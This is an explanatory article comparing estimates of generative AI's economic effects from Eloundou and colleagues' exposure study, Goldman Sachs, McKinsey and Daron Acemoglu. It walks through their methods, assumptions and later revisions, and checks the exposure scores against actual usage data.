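# Goldman Sachs's generative AI forecast compared with estimates by McKinsey, OpenAI and Daron Acemoglu

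## What do the four headline figures measure?

Generative artificial intelligence (AI) is software that produces text, computer code, images or sound in response to a prompt. Its best-known form is the large language model (LLM), the technology behind ChatGPT. Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, researchers began to estimate how generative AI might affect work and output. Four of their studies are still central to the debate.

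Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, estimated how much American work LLMs could speed up. The four worked at OpenAI, the research organisation OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania. Nine days later, the investment bank Goldman Sachs published *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* (Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues, 2023), in which Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani estimated AI's effect on world output. In June, the consulting firm McKinsey published a range in dollars, which Thompson (2023) quotes in a running list of economic studies of AI. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected a far smaller effect in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024).

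| Study | Published | Headline figure | Region | Horizon | Forecast or potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eloundou and colleagues | March 2023 | 80% of workers have at least 10% of their tasks exposed to LLMs; 19% have at least half | US | None | Potential; no estimate of output |
| Hatzius and colleagues (Goldman Sachs) | March 2023 | 7% rise in annual GDP | World | "Eventually" | Potential, dependent on AI's capability and adoption |
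| McKinsey | June 2023 | $2.6–4.4 trillion of value a year | World | None | Potential, across 63 uses |
| Acemoglu | 2024 | Rise of under 1% in total factor productivity | US | Ten years | Forecast, with partial adoption |

Only Acemoglu's row includes a date. Goldman Sachs later gave dates as well. It expected AI to start having a measurable effect on US GDP in 2027 and to add 0.4 percentage points to US growth by 2034.

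### Output, productivity and growth

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything an economy produces in a year. Labour productivity is output per worker or per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labour and capital combined, so it excludes gains from simply adding equipment.

In standard growth accounting, growth in labour productivity equals TFP growth plus capital's share of income times the growth in capital per worker. If TFP rises by 1%, firms invest enough to raise capital per worker by 3%, and capital earns a third of national income, labour productivity rises by 2%. The extra percentage point comes from the rise in capital per worker, called capital deepening. Acemoglu's TFP figure excludes this contribution, while Goldman's GDP figure can include it. McKinsey's dollar figure is a total across a list of business uses and does not correspond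 directly to either productivity measure.

A level effect is how much higher output ends up, while a growth effect is the number of percentage points added to growth each year. Goldman's report contained both. Its 7% figure for world GDP is a level effect. Its figure for US labour productivity is a growth effect, which *Goldman Says AI Will Spur US Productivity Jump, Global Growth* (Bloomberg News) reported as roughly 1.5 percentage points a year over a decade.

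Goldman's one-off gain of 7% is a smaller effect than 1.5 extra percentage points of growth a year for a decade. If productivity starts at 100 and grows by 1.3% a year, the US average Bloomberg gives for the decade through 2022, it reaches 113.8 after ten years. With 1.5 extra points a year it reaches 131.8, about 16% higher. With a one-off gain of 7% it reaches only 121.8, the equivalent of about 0.7 extra points a year. The two Goldman figures can both be right, because the 7% covers the world and the 1.5 points cover the US.

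### How "GPTs are GPTs" scores a job

The remaining term in the table, exposure, is the share of work tasks that AI could do or speed up. Acemoglu starts from the exposure scores in *GPTs are GPTs*, and Goldman Sachs built its own scores from the same government database. The title *GPTs are GPTs* is a pun on the "generative pre-trained transformers" behind ChatGPT and "general-purpose technologies", the economists' term for inventions such as the steam engine that spread widely, keep improving and prompt further inventions.

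The database is O*NET, in which the US government describes occupations by what people do in them. Eloundou and colleagues took 1,016 occupations and their 19,265 tasks, along with 2,087 broader work activities that different occupations can share. For each task and activity, they asked whether an LLM would cut the time a person needs by at least half with no loss of quality. Quality counted as equal if the recipient of the work would not notice or care that an LLM had helped. The labeller had to imagine a worker of average skill with a laptop and OpenAI's most powerful model, which could take in about 2,000 words and had no information about the past year's events.

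The rubric then offers these labels:

- **E0, no exposure.** The LLM saves less than half the time or lowers quality. Repairing equipment falls here, and so does work that needs a great deal of personal contact.
- **E1, direct exposure.** A chatbot alone halves the time. Typical cases are drafting, translating, summarising and coding.
- **E2, exposure through added software.** The chatbot alone is not enough, but one can easily imagine a program built on it that would be, such as one that searches a company's own documents.

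A further label, E3, covers tasks that need image capabilities. The authors merged it with E2 in all their analysis.

People and GPT-4 applied the rubric. The researchers labelled the plainly physical activities themselves, and contractors who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI labelled the remaining activities and a subset of the tasks. An early version of GPT-4 labelled every task using a slightly reworded rubric. The researchers treat the human labels as their main results.

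From the labels come three scores for each occupation. Alpha is the share of tasks marked E1. Beta is the E1 share plus half the E2 share, the discount standing for the extra investment that added software needs. Zeta is the E1 share plus the whole E2 share. Take an invented publicity officer at a small museum, who has ten tasks:

| Label | Tasks | Alpha | Beta | Zeta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | 2: drafting press releases; translating captions | 20% | 20% | 20% |
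| E2 | 4: answering queries from the archive; summarising this week's coverage; making posters; booking interviews | 0% | 20% | 40% |
| E0 | 4: hanging banners; guiding visitors; setting up rooms; hosting donors | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Score** | **10** | **20%** | **40%** | **60%** |

So more than half of this job is exposed by zeta and less than half by the other measures. The figures also depend on how tasks are weighted. In some of its calculations, "GPTs are GPTs" counts "core" tasks, as O*NET defines them, twice as heavily as supplemental ones. If the four E0 tasks here were supplemental and the rest core, beta would rise from 40% to 50% with the same labels.

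### Why one study yields so many percentages

The published percentages differ in what they count (tasks, occupations or workers), in how much of a job has to be exposed, and in which measure they use. These are the main results, from human labels except where the table gives both:

| What the figure counts | Alpha | Beta | Zeta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average task score, human / GPT-4 labels | 15% / 14% | 31% / 35% | 47% / 56% |
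| Occupations at 50% exposure | 2.3% | 21.6% | 47.3% |
| Workers in jobs with about half or more of their tasks exposed | 3% | 19% | 49% |

The 80% and 19% are both beta figures for workers. The 80% is large partly because the threshold is low: in a ten-task job, one E1 task or two E2 tasks are enough to meet it. The 19% also needs careful reading, because a job made up entirely of E2 tasks scores only 50% on beta, even though added software could speed up all of it.

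The other two figures from the 2023 paper are shares of tasks. An LLM alone could speed up about 15% of tasks, and software built on LLMs raises the share to between 47% (human labels) and 56% (GPT-4 labels).

The 2024 *Science* version of *GPTs are GPTs* has different headline figures. It estimates that 1.8% of jobs could have more than half their tasks affected by LLMs with simple interfaces, rising to just over 46% when current and likely future software is included. These figures are close to the 2023 results for alpha and zeta, and the abstract omits the middle measure. Nearly all of the gap between 1.8% and 46% comes from crediting LLMs with software that, in many cases, developers had not yet built.

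Exposure generally rises with pay. No workers in the occupations that require the least preparation have a beta above 50%, compared with 34.5% of workers in occupations that require two to four years of preparation. Neither people nor GPT-4 found any exposed tasks in 34 occupations, including dishwashers and stonemasons.

Alpha is the least reliable of the measures. People and GPT-4 agreed on 81% of alpha labels, but both labeled about 85% of tasks unexposed, and two raters assigning labels at random at those rates would agree about 75% of the time. The correlation between human and GPT-4 labels was only 0.22 for alpha, against 0.59 for beta and 0.65 for zeta.

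### What exposure leaves out

Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, write down a simple model that makes the gaps easy to see. The proportional gain in productivity across the economy is the sum, over all tasks, of

ω × a × g

where ω is the task's share of all work, a is the share of workers who use AI for it, and g is the proportional gain in output per hour among those who do. Halving the time for a task doubles output per hour, so an exposure label records only whether g could reach 100%. It gives no value for g and nothing at all about a.

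Suppose exposed tasks make up 20% of work and AI raises output in them by 40%. Productivity rises by 2% if a quarter of workers use AI and by 8% if all of them do, but the exposure score is the same in both cases.

Eloundou and colleagues said they were not predicting when LLMs would develop further or how fast firms would adopt them. Their rubric doesn't include prices, so a task counts as exposed even if the software would cost more than the labour it saves. It also doesn't distinguish tools that assist a worker from tools that replace one. The researchers guessed that actual time savings would be smaller than their estimates, and they conceded that most of the analysis fails if jobs do not really break down into tasks.

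They also named a weakness in the labelling. The annotators knew LLMs well but came from a narrow range of occupations, and they mostly did not know which occupation a task belonged to. For example, both casino cashiers and online merchants "execute sales or other financial transactions", but only the merchants do it entirely on a computer.

### Re-scoring with newer models

Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Exposure Scores*, a review from the research group Cohere Labs, found that policy studies still rely on the 2023 scores, often without the original caveats. Updating the scores with a current model gives results that depend heavily on which model is used. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, applied the same rubric to the same tasks with ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5, and average exposure differed 3.6-fold between models.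 Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, an account of the same research, gives the range as 14% to 51% of the average job's tasks. The share of occupations at "high risk" ranged from 3% to 51%.

Better AI should raise exposure and presumably explains some of the change since 2023, but it cannot explain why three models of roughly the same generation disagree this much. Each model applies phrases such as "easy to imagine" differently, and all three are examples of the technology they are rating.

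It is less clear whether the ranking of jobs is more consistent across models than the level of the scores. Northwestern University reports that the models' rankings barely correlate. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) found more agreement. Nine AI raters scored British jobs, and each rater's ranking had a correlation of between 0.70 and 0.78 with the original GPT-4 scores.

*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) measures what AI could learn through reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and its measure correlates with beta at 0.91 to 0.92. Without tasks that need a physical presence, the correlation falls to between 0.38 and 0.43. Part of that fall is a statistical effect of using a narrower set of tasks, which leaves less variation to match. Still, raters seem to agree readily on which work is physical, such as roofing, and much less readily on which desk work AI can do. Beta's half-weight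 for exposure that depends on software integration is another weakness. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) finds that the credit given to such exposure affects which occupations count as exposed more than any other choice does.

### Scores against actual use

A firmer test of the scores came in March 2026, when Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, compared them with its own usage records. It found that 97% of Claude's observed use was on tasks that the 2023 study had rated E1 or E2, so the rubric was good at identifying tasks where AI would see little use. It was much less informative about how far use would extend. In computer and mathematical occupations, beta gave a theoretical reach of 94%, while Claude covered 33% of tasks.

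OpenAI ran a similar check on the study its own staff had co-written. In *The AI jobs transition framework*, Richmond (2026) compared the exposure scores with work-related ChatGPT use. In the jobs Richmond classes as most open to automation, theoretical exposure was 90.0% and realised exposure was 23.8%. The realised figure is an index of how ChatGPT use compares with the time people spend on each task, not the share of work ChatGPT handles. Richmond concludes that exposure alone is too crude a measure to predict which jobs AI will disrupt first.

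Chat records are also flawed, because they cover only the people who use one company's product. In *Who Uses AI?*, Yin and Ogut (2026) replaced one platform's records with another's while keeping their method the same, and the estimated effect on employment changed by a factor of 1.9.

The survey by Bick and colleagues avoids that problem by asking a nationally representative sample of US workers, including those who don't use generative AI, which of their main tasks they use it for. In May 2026, 45% of workers used it for their job. Across occupations, alpha explained about 5% of the differences in adoption, beta 40% and zeta 50%. Zeta looked the most speculative of the three in 2023 but has matched adoption best, probably because the tools it assumed now exist.

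Zeta predicts that 54% of receptionists use generative AI, but only 8% do. Medical secretaries and bank tellers also use it far less than predicted, which Bick and colleagues attribute to confidentiality rules, fixed procedures and perhaps limited technical skills. Construction equipment operators use it more than predicted, at 61% rather than 20%, though an occupation needed only 20 respondents to be included in the comparison. Zeta explains only about 8% of the variation in whether individual workers use AI, because people with the same job differ so much.

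People also use AI for tasks outside their own occupations. Chin and Richmond (2026) found in *Work at the Frontier* that 43.5% of ChatGPT messages about occupation-specific tasks concerned a task historically associated with an occupation other than the user's own. Adding up a fixed list of tasks for each job misses that change.

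## How do Goldman Sachs and McKinsey turn automatable work into economic gains?

Turning an exposure score into an economic estimate requires an assumption about what happens to the time AI saves. A worker might use it to produce more, the firm might cut the job, or the hours might be wasted. Briggs and Kodnani at Goldman Sachs sorted workers into groups and assigned each group a productivity effect. McKinsey estimated the dollar value of the savings one business function at a time, then ran a separate calculation for the whole workforce.

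### Goldman's route from tasks to jobs

Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues counted 13 of O*NET's 39 broad work activities as open to automation by generative AI, including getting information, analysing data and scheduling. O*NET also rates difficulty on a seven-point scale, and the Goldman baseline assumes that AI can do anything up to level 4. In administrative work, for example, the baseline counts completing tax forms for a small business (level 4) as automatable, but not serving as benefits director of a large computer sales firm (level 6).

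For each occupation, the economists estimated the share of work AI could do by averaging over the essential tasks, giving more weight to important and complex ones. They assumed that AI could not automate occupations with a lot of outdoor or physical work. About two-thirds of US occupations had some exposure, and in most of those AI could do between a quarter and half of the workload. Weighting occupations by employment gave the headline estimate that 25% of US work is exposed. The share was 46% in office and administrative support, 44% in law and 6% in construction.

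Goldman estimated that AI could automate 18% of work worldwide, after adjusting for each country's mix of industries and assuming that AI would not affect farming in emerging economies. The widely quoted figure of 300 million jobs comes from this estimate. It expresses the amount of automatable work as full-time jobs, and Goldman did not predict that 300 million people would lose their jobs.

Hatzius and colleagues then converted shares of tasks into numbers of workers. They assumed that AI would replace a worker if it could do at least half of the job, assist the worker if it could do 10–49%, and make no difference below 10%. With those cut-offs, AI replaces 7% of US workers, assists 63% and leaves 30% unaffected. They chose the cut-offs "for illustration", but used the 7% directly in their productivity estimate. The 50% cut-off is also abrupt, because a job is eliminated if AI could do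 50% of it but kept whole if AI could do 49%.

### From jobs to productivity

Three effects then add up to the gain in labour productivity:

- **Displacement.** AI takes over some jobs, so the economy produces the same output with fewer workers.
- **Re-employment.** Most of the displaced workers find other jobs, which Goldman assumes are only slightly less productive than the old ones.
- **Higher output from everyone AI assists.** These workers put at least some of the time they save into producing more.

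If 100 workers each produce one unit and AI takes over the work of seven of them, output stays at 100 units. If all seven then find jobs in which they produce 0.9 units each, output rises to 106.3 units, before counting any gain from the workers AI assists.

Goldman's total came to just under 1.5 percentage points of extra US productivity growth a year for ten years. The ten years start when about half of businesses have adopted generative AI, rather than in 2023, because productivity began to rise faster at roughly that level of adoption after the arrival of the electric motor and the personal computer. Both booms began about 20 years after the invention and added around 1.5 points a year for a decade. The match with Goldman's estimate is encouraging, but it is limited evidence because it rests on only two precedents.

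Changing one assumption at a time moves the result a long way:

| Scenario | Extra US productivity growth, points a year |
|---|---|
| Much less powerful AI (difficulty 2) | 0.3 |
| Gains spread over 30 years | 0.5 |
| Gains spread over 20 years | 0.7 |
| Slightly less powerful AI | 0.8 |
| No displacement | 1.2 in the text, 1.3 in the chart |
| **Baseline (difficulty 4, ten years)** | **1.5** |
| Slightly more powerful AI | 2.4 |
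| More displacement | 2.4 |
| Much more powerful AI (difficulty 6) | 2.9 |

In the upper half of the table, the share of work exposed to automation rises only from 25% in the baseline to 27% with the most powerful AI, yet the productivity gain almost doubles. Hatzius and colleagues don't explain this. A likely reason is that slightly more capable AI pushes many jobs over the 50% line, above which they count the whole job as automated. If so, the high scenarios depend heavily on a cut-off they chose for illustration.

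### Old evidence for a new technology

Without displacement, the only remaining effect is the higher output of workers who keep their jobs. That effect still adds 1.2 or 1.3 points, so it accounts for most of the baseline.

Goldman based the size of the productivity boost on five academic studies, published between 2019 and 2022, of firms that had adopted AI. The studies' estimates of the extra growth in output per worker ranged from 1.7 to 6.8 percentage points a year, with a median of 2.6. One of the lower estimates, 1.9 points, comes from a paper Acemoglu co-wrote. Goldman's baseline seems to use the low end of the range, since 2 points a year for 63% of workers would add about 1.3 points across the economy.

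All five studies came out before ChatGPT was widely used, so the AI in them was mostly software for prediction and classification. Hatzius and colleagues conceded that this difference makes the results "hard to extrapolate". Generative AI could well do more for an office worker than those tools did. The gains could also be smaller, because early adopters tend to be the firms with the most to gain, and some of their growth may come from taking customers from rivals, which adds nothing to the national total. Goldman applied a boost similar to the one in these studies to nearly two-thirds of the workforce for a decade.

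### The missing step to 7%

Goldman's best-known number, a 7% rise in world GDP (almost $7 trillion), is harder to reconstruct. Hatzius and colleagues put the gain in productivity growth at 1.4 points a year worldwide, almost as high as the 1.5 points for the US, so the difference in region explains little of the gap between 1.5 points a year and 7%. Over ten years, 1.4 points a year compounds to about 15%. They give the 7% figure right after the 1.4-point estimate, without showing a calculation that connects the two.

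In July, Kamel (2023), in *Generative AI set to boost global labour productivity in next decade*, gave a partial explanation, quoting Goldman as saying that 7% was the direct effect. The total could be closer to 13% if few workers were permanently displaced and the capital stock grew in line with productivity. Cabral (2023), in *Generative AI's economic contribution likely to rise, Goldman Sachs says*, reported that by October Goldman was using a baseline of 10–15%. That range assumes that no displaced worker stays permanently out of work and that capital grows in line with productivity.

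The 7% therefore appears to leave out most of the capital deepening that would follow a rise in productivity, but that omission doesn't fully explain the figure. In Nathan and Grimberg's *Gen AI* (2024), a Goldman collection on AI spending, Briggs later removed the effect of extra capital from a 15% gain by multiplying it by labour's share of output, 62%, which gave about 9%. The same calculation reduces 13% to about 8%, still above 7%. Permanent job losses don't readily explain the remaining gap, because the March baseline already assumed that most displaced workers would find new jobs. The 7% is best read as a cautious early estimate, which Goldman replaced within seven months.

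### What Goldman actually forecast

These numbers were not forecasts. In March 2023, Hatzius and colleagues said the uncertainty was too great to include AI in the bank's baseline economic outlook. They added it in October, but with much smaller gains. Anstey reported for Bloomberg that Goldman expected AI to add 0.1 percentage points to US growth in 2027 and 0.4 points in 2034. It expected gains of 0.3 points in the euro area and 0.2 points in China by 2034.

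Slow adoption explains much of the difference between 1.5 and 0.4 percentage points. Goldman Sachs also reasoned that ordinary forecasts already assume a steady supply of new technology, so adding all of AI's contribution would count some progress twice. Its other reason was that productivity growth tends to slow over time, and AI may partly offset that slowdown instead of raising growth above its past rate.

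These adjustments lead to two very different totals for the same forecast. If the boost climbs evenly from 0.1 points in 2027 to 0.4 in 2034, US GDP ends up about 2% higher than Goldman had previously projected. Yet Briggs told readers of *Gen AI* that the forecast amounted to a 6.1% uplift by 2034. The larger figure compares the economy with one that has no AI, in which productivity growth would have been slower. It also adds back the growth lost when firms move investment from other technologies to AI. The 2% is therefore the growth beyond what people expected, while the 6.1% measures how much of future output will depend on AI.

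Goldman's long-run view has changed little since then. In a Goldman Sachs interview a year after the original report, Briggs still expected no large effect on productivity until more firms used AI in regular production. When DeepSeek and other Chinese companies reportedly built advanced models at lower cost, Goldman Sachs suggested that cheaper AI could speed up adoption.

Goldman's *What Is the US Economy's Potential Growth Rate?* (2025) projects that US productivity will grow by 1.7% a year through 2029 and 1.9% in the early 2030s. Potential GDP growth, the pace the economy can sustain, rises from 2.1% to 2.3%. Goldman credits AI with the acceleration but doesn't separate its contribution from that of other factors. In October 2023, Goldman forecast the same 2.3% growth rate for 2034, a few years later than it does now. Its jobs forecast has also barely changed. Fortune (2026) reported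 that Goldman expected AI to eventually displace 6–7% of workers, about 11 million jobs.

Goldman's more recent figures for AI's effect on growth mostly concern investment rather than productivity. Building data centres adds to GDP during construction, whether or not anyone later works faster. This effect has been small because much of the equipment is imported. Jan Hatzius, Goldman's chief economist, put the contribution in 2025 at "basically zero", according to Tom's Guide, and said that much of the spending adds to output in Taiwan and South Korea instead. Goldman Sachs' *Understanding the Macro Impact of AI* (2026) put the net contribution at about 0.1 points by September 2026. That equals the bank's 2023 forecast for 2027 but doesn't confirm it, because the forecast was about productivity.

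### McKinsey's price list

In *The Economic Potential of Generative AI* (June 2023), Michael Chui, Eric Hazan and colleagues at McKinsey started from business problems rather than jobs. They listed 63 uses of generative AI across 16 business functions, estimated how much each could raise productivity, and applied that gain to what companies worldwide spend on the relevant function. The total was $2.6–4.4 trillion a year, about three-quarters of it in customer operations, marketing and sales, software engineering, and research and development.

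For example, Chui and colleagues valued the potential gain in customer care at 30–45% of what companies spend on it. A retailer that spends $10 million a year on customer care could therefore gain $3–4.5 million a year.

That range was based partly on a study of a company with about 5,000 support agents, where an AI assistant raised the number of issues resolved per hour by 14%. On its own, that would cut the labour cost of each issue by about 12%, far short of 30%. The rest has to come from chatbots that deal with customers directly, which McKinsey thought could reduce the contacts handled by people by up to half. If chatbots take a quarter of the retailer's queries and agents handle the rest 12% more cheaply, the bill falls to about $6.6 million, a saving of 34%. This assumes that the whole budget pays for agents' time and that the chatbots cost nothing to run. The larger part of the saving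 comes from the chatbots, so it relies on McKinsey's judgement about how many agents companies could do without rather than on the workplace study.

McKinsey converted extra revenue into an equivalent saving on the spending that produced it, to avoid assuming that any market grows. The resulting trillions are not necessarily profits, although Cabral described them that way. If every retailer cuts its customer-care costs by a third, for example, competition may lead them to pass much of the saving on to shoppers.

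### The whole workforce, and the overlap

Because a list of 63 uses leaves out most of what people do at work, McKinsey's other method covered about 2,100 detailed work activities in some 850 occupations. For each activity, the researchers judged whether technology could perform it as well as the work requires, then estimated the value of the time the technology could save.

McKinsey concluded that generative AI and other existing technologies, including robots and older software, could together automate activities that take up 60–70% of employees' time. This figure isn't directly comparable with Goldman's 25% because it covers more than generative AI and measures what is technically possible before considering cost.

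The two methods overlap. An hour saved in customer care appears once as a lower cost in the list of business uses and again as a more productive worker in the count of activities. With the duplication removed, generative AI is worth $6.1–7.9 trillion a year, so counting the rest of the workforce's activities adds $3.5 trillion at each end of the range. McKinsey then added its estimate for older kinds of AI, such as the systems that forecast demand or detect fraud:

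| What the total includes | Trillion dollars a year |
|---|---|
| The 63 business uses of generative AI | 2.6–4.4 |
| All uses of generative AI, overlap removed | 6.1–7.9 |
| Older AI alone | 11.0–17.7 |
| All AI | 17.1–25.6 |

More than two-thirds of the largest total therefore does not come from generative AI. In the introduction to *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu mistakenly presents the $17.1–25.6 trillion as McKinsey's estimate for generative AI, which is about three times the correct figure. The error does not affect his own result, which does not use McKinsey's totals, but it makes the two sides look further apart than they are.

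McKinsey's dollar totals are not tied to a date, so it modelled adoption separately. In its scenarios, a technology takes eight to 27 years to go from first use to peak use, and half of today's work activities are automated sometime between 2030 and 2060. Under these scenarios, generative AI would add 0.1–0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth through 2040. All automation technologies together would add 0.5–3.4 points, with generative AI accounting for about a fifth of the total at either end of the range. For both estimates, McKinsey assumes that workers use the hours they save productively elsewhere.

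Even at its upper end, McKinsey's growth estimate for generative AI is well below Goldman's 1.4 points a year for the world. Much of the difference arises because Goldman's ten years begin once half of businesses are already using the technology, whereas McKinsey's period includes the early years of slow adoption. Over the 17 years from 2023 to 2040, McKinsey's extra 0.1–0.6 points a year compounds to roughly 2–11%, a range that includes Goldman's original 7%.

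In *Agents, Robots, and Us*, published in November 2025, the McKinsey Global Institute, the firm's research arm, estimated that existing technology could in theory automate 57% of US work hours, 44% through software agents and 13% through robots. It put the potential economic value at about $2.9 trillion by 2030. This figure isn't comparable with McKinsey's 2023 range of $2.6–4.4 trillion, although it falls inside it. The earlier range covered 63 uses of generative AI worldwide with no deadline, while the newer figure covers the US alone up to 2030, includes physical work by robots and depends on how quickly companies redesign their work.

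## How does Acemoglu get less than 1% over ten years?

Goldman Sachs and McKinsey estimated how much work AI could do and what that work would be worth. Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, also considered how much of it would be profitable for firms to give to AI within ten years. He estimated that AI will affect 4.6% of the US economy's tasks in that period and cut their cost by an average of 14.4%. Multiplying the two gives a rise in TFP of 0.66% over the decade, or about 0.07% a year. The estimate covers generative AI and other kinds, such as image recognition.

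### An economy made of tasks

In Acemoglu's model, producing anything requires a range of tasks, and either workers or capital (machines and software) can do each one. Firms give each task to whichever does it more cheaply. AI can change such an economy in four ways:

- **Automation.** AI takes over tasks that people used to do.
- **Task complementarity.** AI makes people more productive in tasks they keep, for example by giving them better information or handling the routine parts.
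- **Deeper automation.** AI improves tasks that machines already do, such as parts of IT security.
- **New tasks.** AI makes possible work and products that did not exist before.

The 0.66% includes only automation and task complementarity. Acemoglu left out deeper automation because generative AI mostly affects tasks that robots and older software don't already do.

### Hulten's theorem

To get from savings on single tasks to the productivity of a whole economy, Acemoglu used Hulten's theorem. For small improvements, it gives:

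rise in TFP = affected tasks' share of GDP × average cost savings in those tasks

If bookkeeping makes up 2% of GDP and AI cuts its cost by 10%, TFP rises by 0.2%.

The formula can be this simple because, in a competitive economy, the price of a task reflects what a little more of it would add to output, which makes shares of GDP the right weights. Firms have also already put workers and machines to their most productive uses. When one task becomes slightly cheaper, firms move some resources around, but those resources were worth almost the same in their old use, so moving them adds almost nothing. The formula is the same whether AI replaces a worker or assists one, but the model assumes that everyone whose task disappears finds other work.

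As the savings grow, the gains from moving resources stop being negligible. Suppose a task makes up 20% of all costs and firms substitute between tasks as readily as Acemoglu assumes (an elasticity of 0.5). If the task becomes 10% cheaper, the formula gives a 2% fall in total costs, and an exact calculation gives 2.04%. If it becomes 50% cheaper, the formula gives a 10% fall, and the exact calculation gives 11.4%.

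With Acemoglu's own inputs, the exact calculation raises the result only from 0.66% to 0.69%, so the approximation does not explain why his estimate is low. The approximation is also fairly accurate for much larger changes. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) modelled an extreme scenario in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and estimated a TFP gain of 13.4% over six years. Simply multiplying their inputs gives 14.4%, according to the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online calculator for comparing such estimates.

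A more serious limit is that the theorem leaves out new products, because a product nobody makes yet has no share of GDP to multiply. The theorem can also fail where monopolies or other distortions keep workers and capital out of their best uses, because moving them to better uses can then raise output by itself.

### How much work AI will affect

The full calculation has four inputs:

| Step | Value | Where it comes from |
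|---|---|---|
| Share of US work exposed to AI | 20% | Eloundou and colleagues' data |
| Share of exposed work that is profitable to give to AI within ten years | 23% | A study of computer vision |
| **Share of GDP affected** (20% × 23%) | **4.6%** | |
| Labour cost savings | 27% | Two experiments |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | US national accounts |
| **Overall cost savings** (27% × 53.5%) | **14.4%** | |
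| **Rise in TFP** (4.6% × 14.4%) | **0.66%** | |

For the first input, Acemoglu used a more detailed set of scores from the *GPTs are GPTs* project, in which GPT-4 estimated how much of each task AI could automate: none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all. He counted a task as exposed only if the estimate was more than half, which left 4,089 of roughly 19,000 tasks. He then weighted occupations by their total wages and got an exposed share of 20%, which he treated as a share of GDP. He left out zeta, the broadest exposure score, because he considered it too speculative for the near future. Zeta later turned out to match actual use best.

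Exposure scores don't account for cost, so Acemoglu used a study by Svanberg and colleagues to estimate how many exposed tasks would be profitable to automate within ten years. They had compared the costs and benefits of automating visual tasks and, by Acemoglu's account, found that automation would be profitable for 23% of the tasks exposed to computer vision.

Applying that 23% to all exposed work is the boldest assumption in the calculation. Acemoglu wrote that it was "not an innocuous step", since the profitable share could be different for language models, but he had no comparable figure for them. The share could be higher for language models because a computer vision system that inspects goods may need its own cameras and training data, whereas an office worker can start using a chatbot with just a laptop.

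The 23% also leaves out future falls in the cost of AI. If the cost of computer vision fell by 10% a year, the profitable share would rise to as much as 30% and the TFP gain to about 0.9%. Acemoglu considered a decline that fast "quite aggressive", because cheaper chips do not make programming or data cheaper. He still said the share of affected tasks was the only input that could change his result by much.

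### How much AI saves

Acemoglu based the 27% on experiments that compared people with and without an AI tool. Noy and Zhang gave people from a range of white-collar occupations writing tasks designed to take 20 to 30 minutes, such as press releases and short reports. Participants with ChatGPT finished 40% faster, and their work scored 18% higher for quality.

In the customer-service study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, which McKinsey also used, agents with an AI assistant worked about 14% faster, with no statistically significant change in quality. The best fifth of agents did not improve.

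Acemoglu gets 27% by averaging 40% and 14%. He leaves out the improvement in writing quality, which makes the figure a little low. He also treats a 14% gain in speed as a 14% cut in labour costs, when the cut is closer to 12%, but correcting for that only lowers the final result to about 0.64%. More importantly, the average of two such different results is a weak basis for estimating savings across thousands of tasks.

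Acemoglu left a third experiment out of his baseline. Peng and colleagues asked freelance programmers to build a web server in JavaScript, and those with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot finished 55.8% faster. He thought this result unlikely to carry over to other work because the task was unusually well defined and Copilot had trained extensively on that kind of code. Including the experiment would raise the labour cost savings to 36% and the TFP gain to 0.89%.

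These experiments measure savings on labour alone, but most tasks also need equipment, software or buildings. In industries where exposed tasks are common, labour accounts for 53.5% of costs on average. A 27% saving on labour therefore reduces the total cost of a task by 14.4%.

Acemoglu regarded the resulting 0.66% as an upper bound. Fewer than 1.5% of US businesses had invested in AI in 2019, and many exposed tasks are in small and medium-sized firms, which he expected to adopt AI slowly. Reorganising work around a new technology also takes time, and one study he cites predicted that digital technologies would need at least 20 years to bring large productivity gains. He did not adjust the 0.66% for either delay. The 2019 figure is out of date now that nearly half of US workers use generative AI for their jobs.

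### Easy and hard tasks

Acemoglu adjusted his estimate because he thought the tasks in the experiments were unusually suitable for AI. He calls a task easy to learn, even if people find it difficult, when it has a clear measure of success and a simple link between actions and their results. Boiling an egg and writing a standard piece of code are both examples.

Hard-to-learn tasks lack these features. Acemoglu's example is diagnosing a persistent cough, whose cause can depend on many interacting details of a patient's history. He argued that AI has no large, reliable record of successful diagnoses to learn from, so it has to imitate doctors. Without a clear measure of success, it is also hard to tell which doctors are worth imitating. He therefore expected AI to perform such tasks about as well as an average person, which limits the savings.

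To separate easy tasks from hard ones, Acemoglu and his research assistant started with the verbs in the O*NET task descriptions. They took "transcribe" and "compute" as signs of an easy task, and "diagnose" and "advise" as signs of a hard one. They also classified broader work activities and 500 individual tasks by hand, then trained a machine-learning model to sort the rest. Easy tasks made up 72.6% of exposed work, measured by wages.

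No experiment had measured savings on hard tasks, so Acemoglu assumed 7% of labour costs, half the customer-service result. After adjusting for labour's share of costs, that becomes 3.7%. The new total is:

(3.3% of GDP × 14.4%) + (1.3% of GDP × 3.7%) ≈ 0.53%

The 7% saving on hard tasks is a guess, but changing it has little effect on the estimate. If AI saved nothing on hard tasks, TFP would still rise by 0.48%, and if it saved as much as on easy ones, the estimate would return to 0.66%.

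### From TFP to GDP and wages

Capital deepening makes GDP rise by more than TFP. If capital grows in line with output, the GDP gain equals the TFP gain divided by one minus capital's share of income. Acemoglu put that share at 43%, so the GDP gain is about 1.75 times the TFP gain. That comes to 0.93% with the adjustment for hard tasks and 1.16% without it.

He also estimated that if firms invested as heavily as they did during earlier waves of automation, GDP would rise by 1.4% with the adjustment and 1.56% without it. These are upper bounds, because he assumed that firms make all the investment within ten years and that raising the money does not become more expensive. People would benefit by less than the additional output, because they would have to consume less to pay for the investment.

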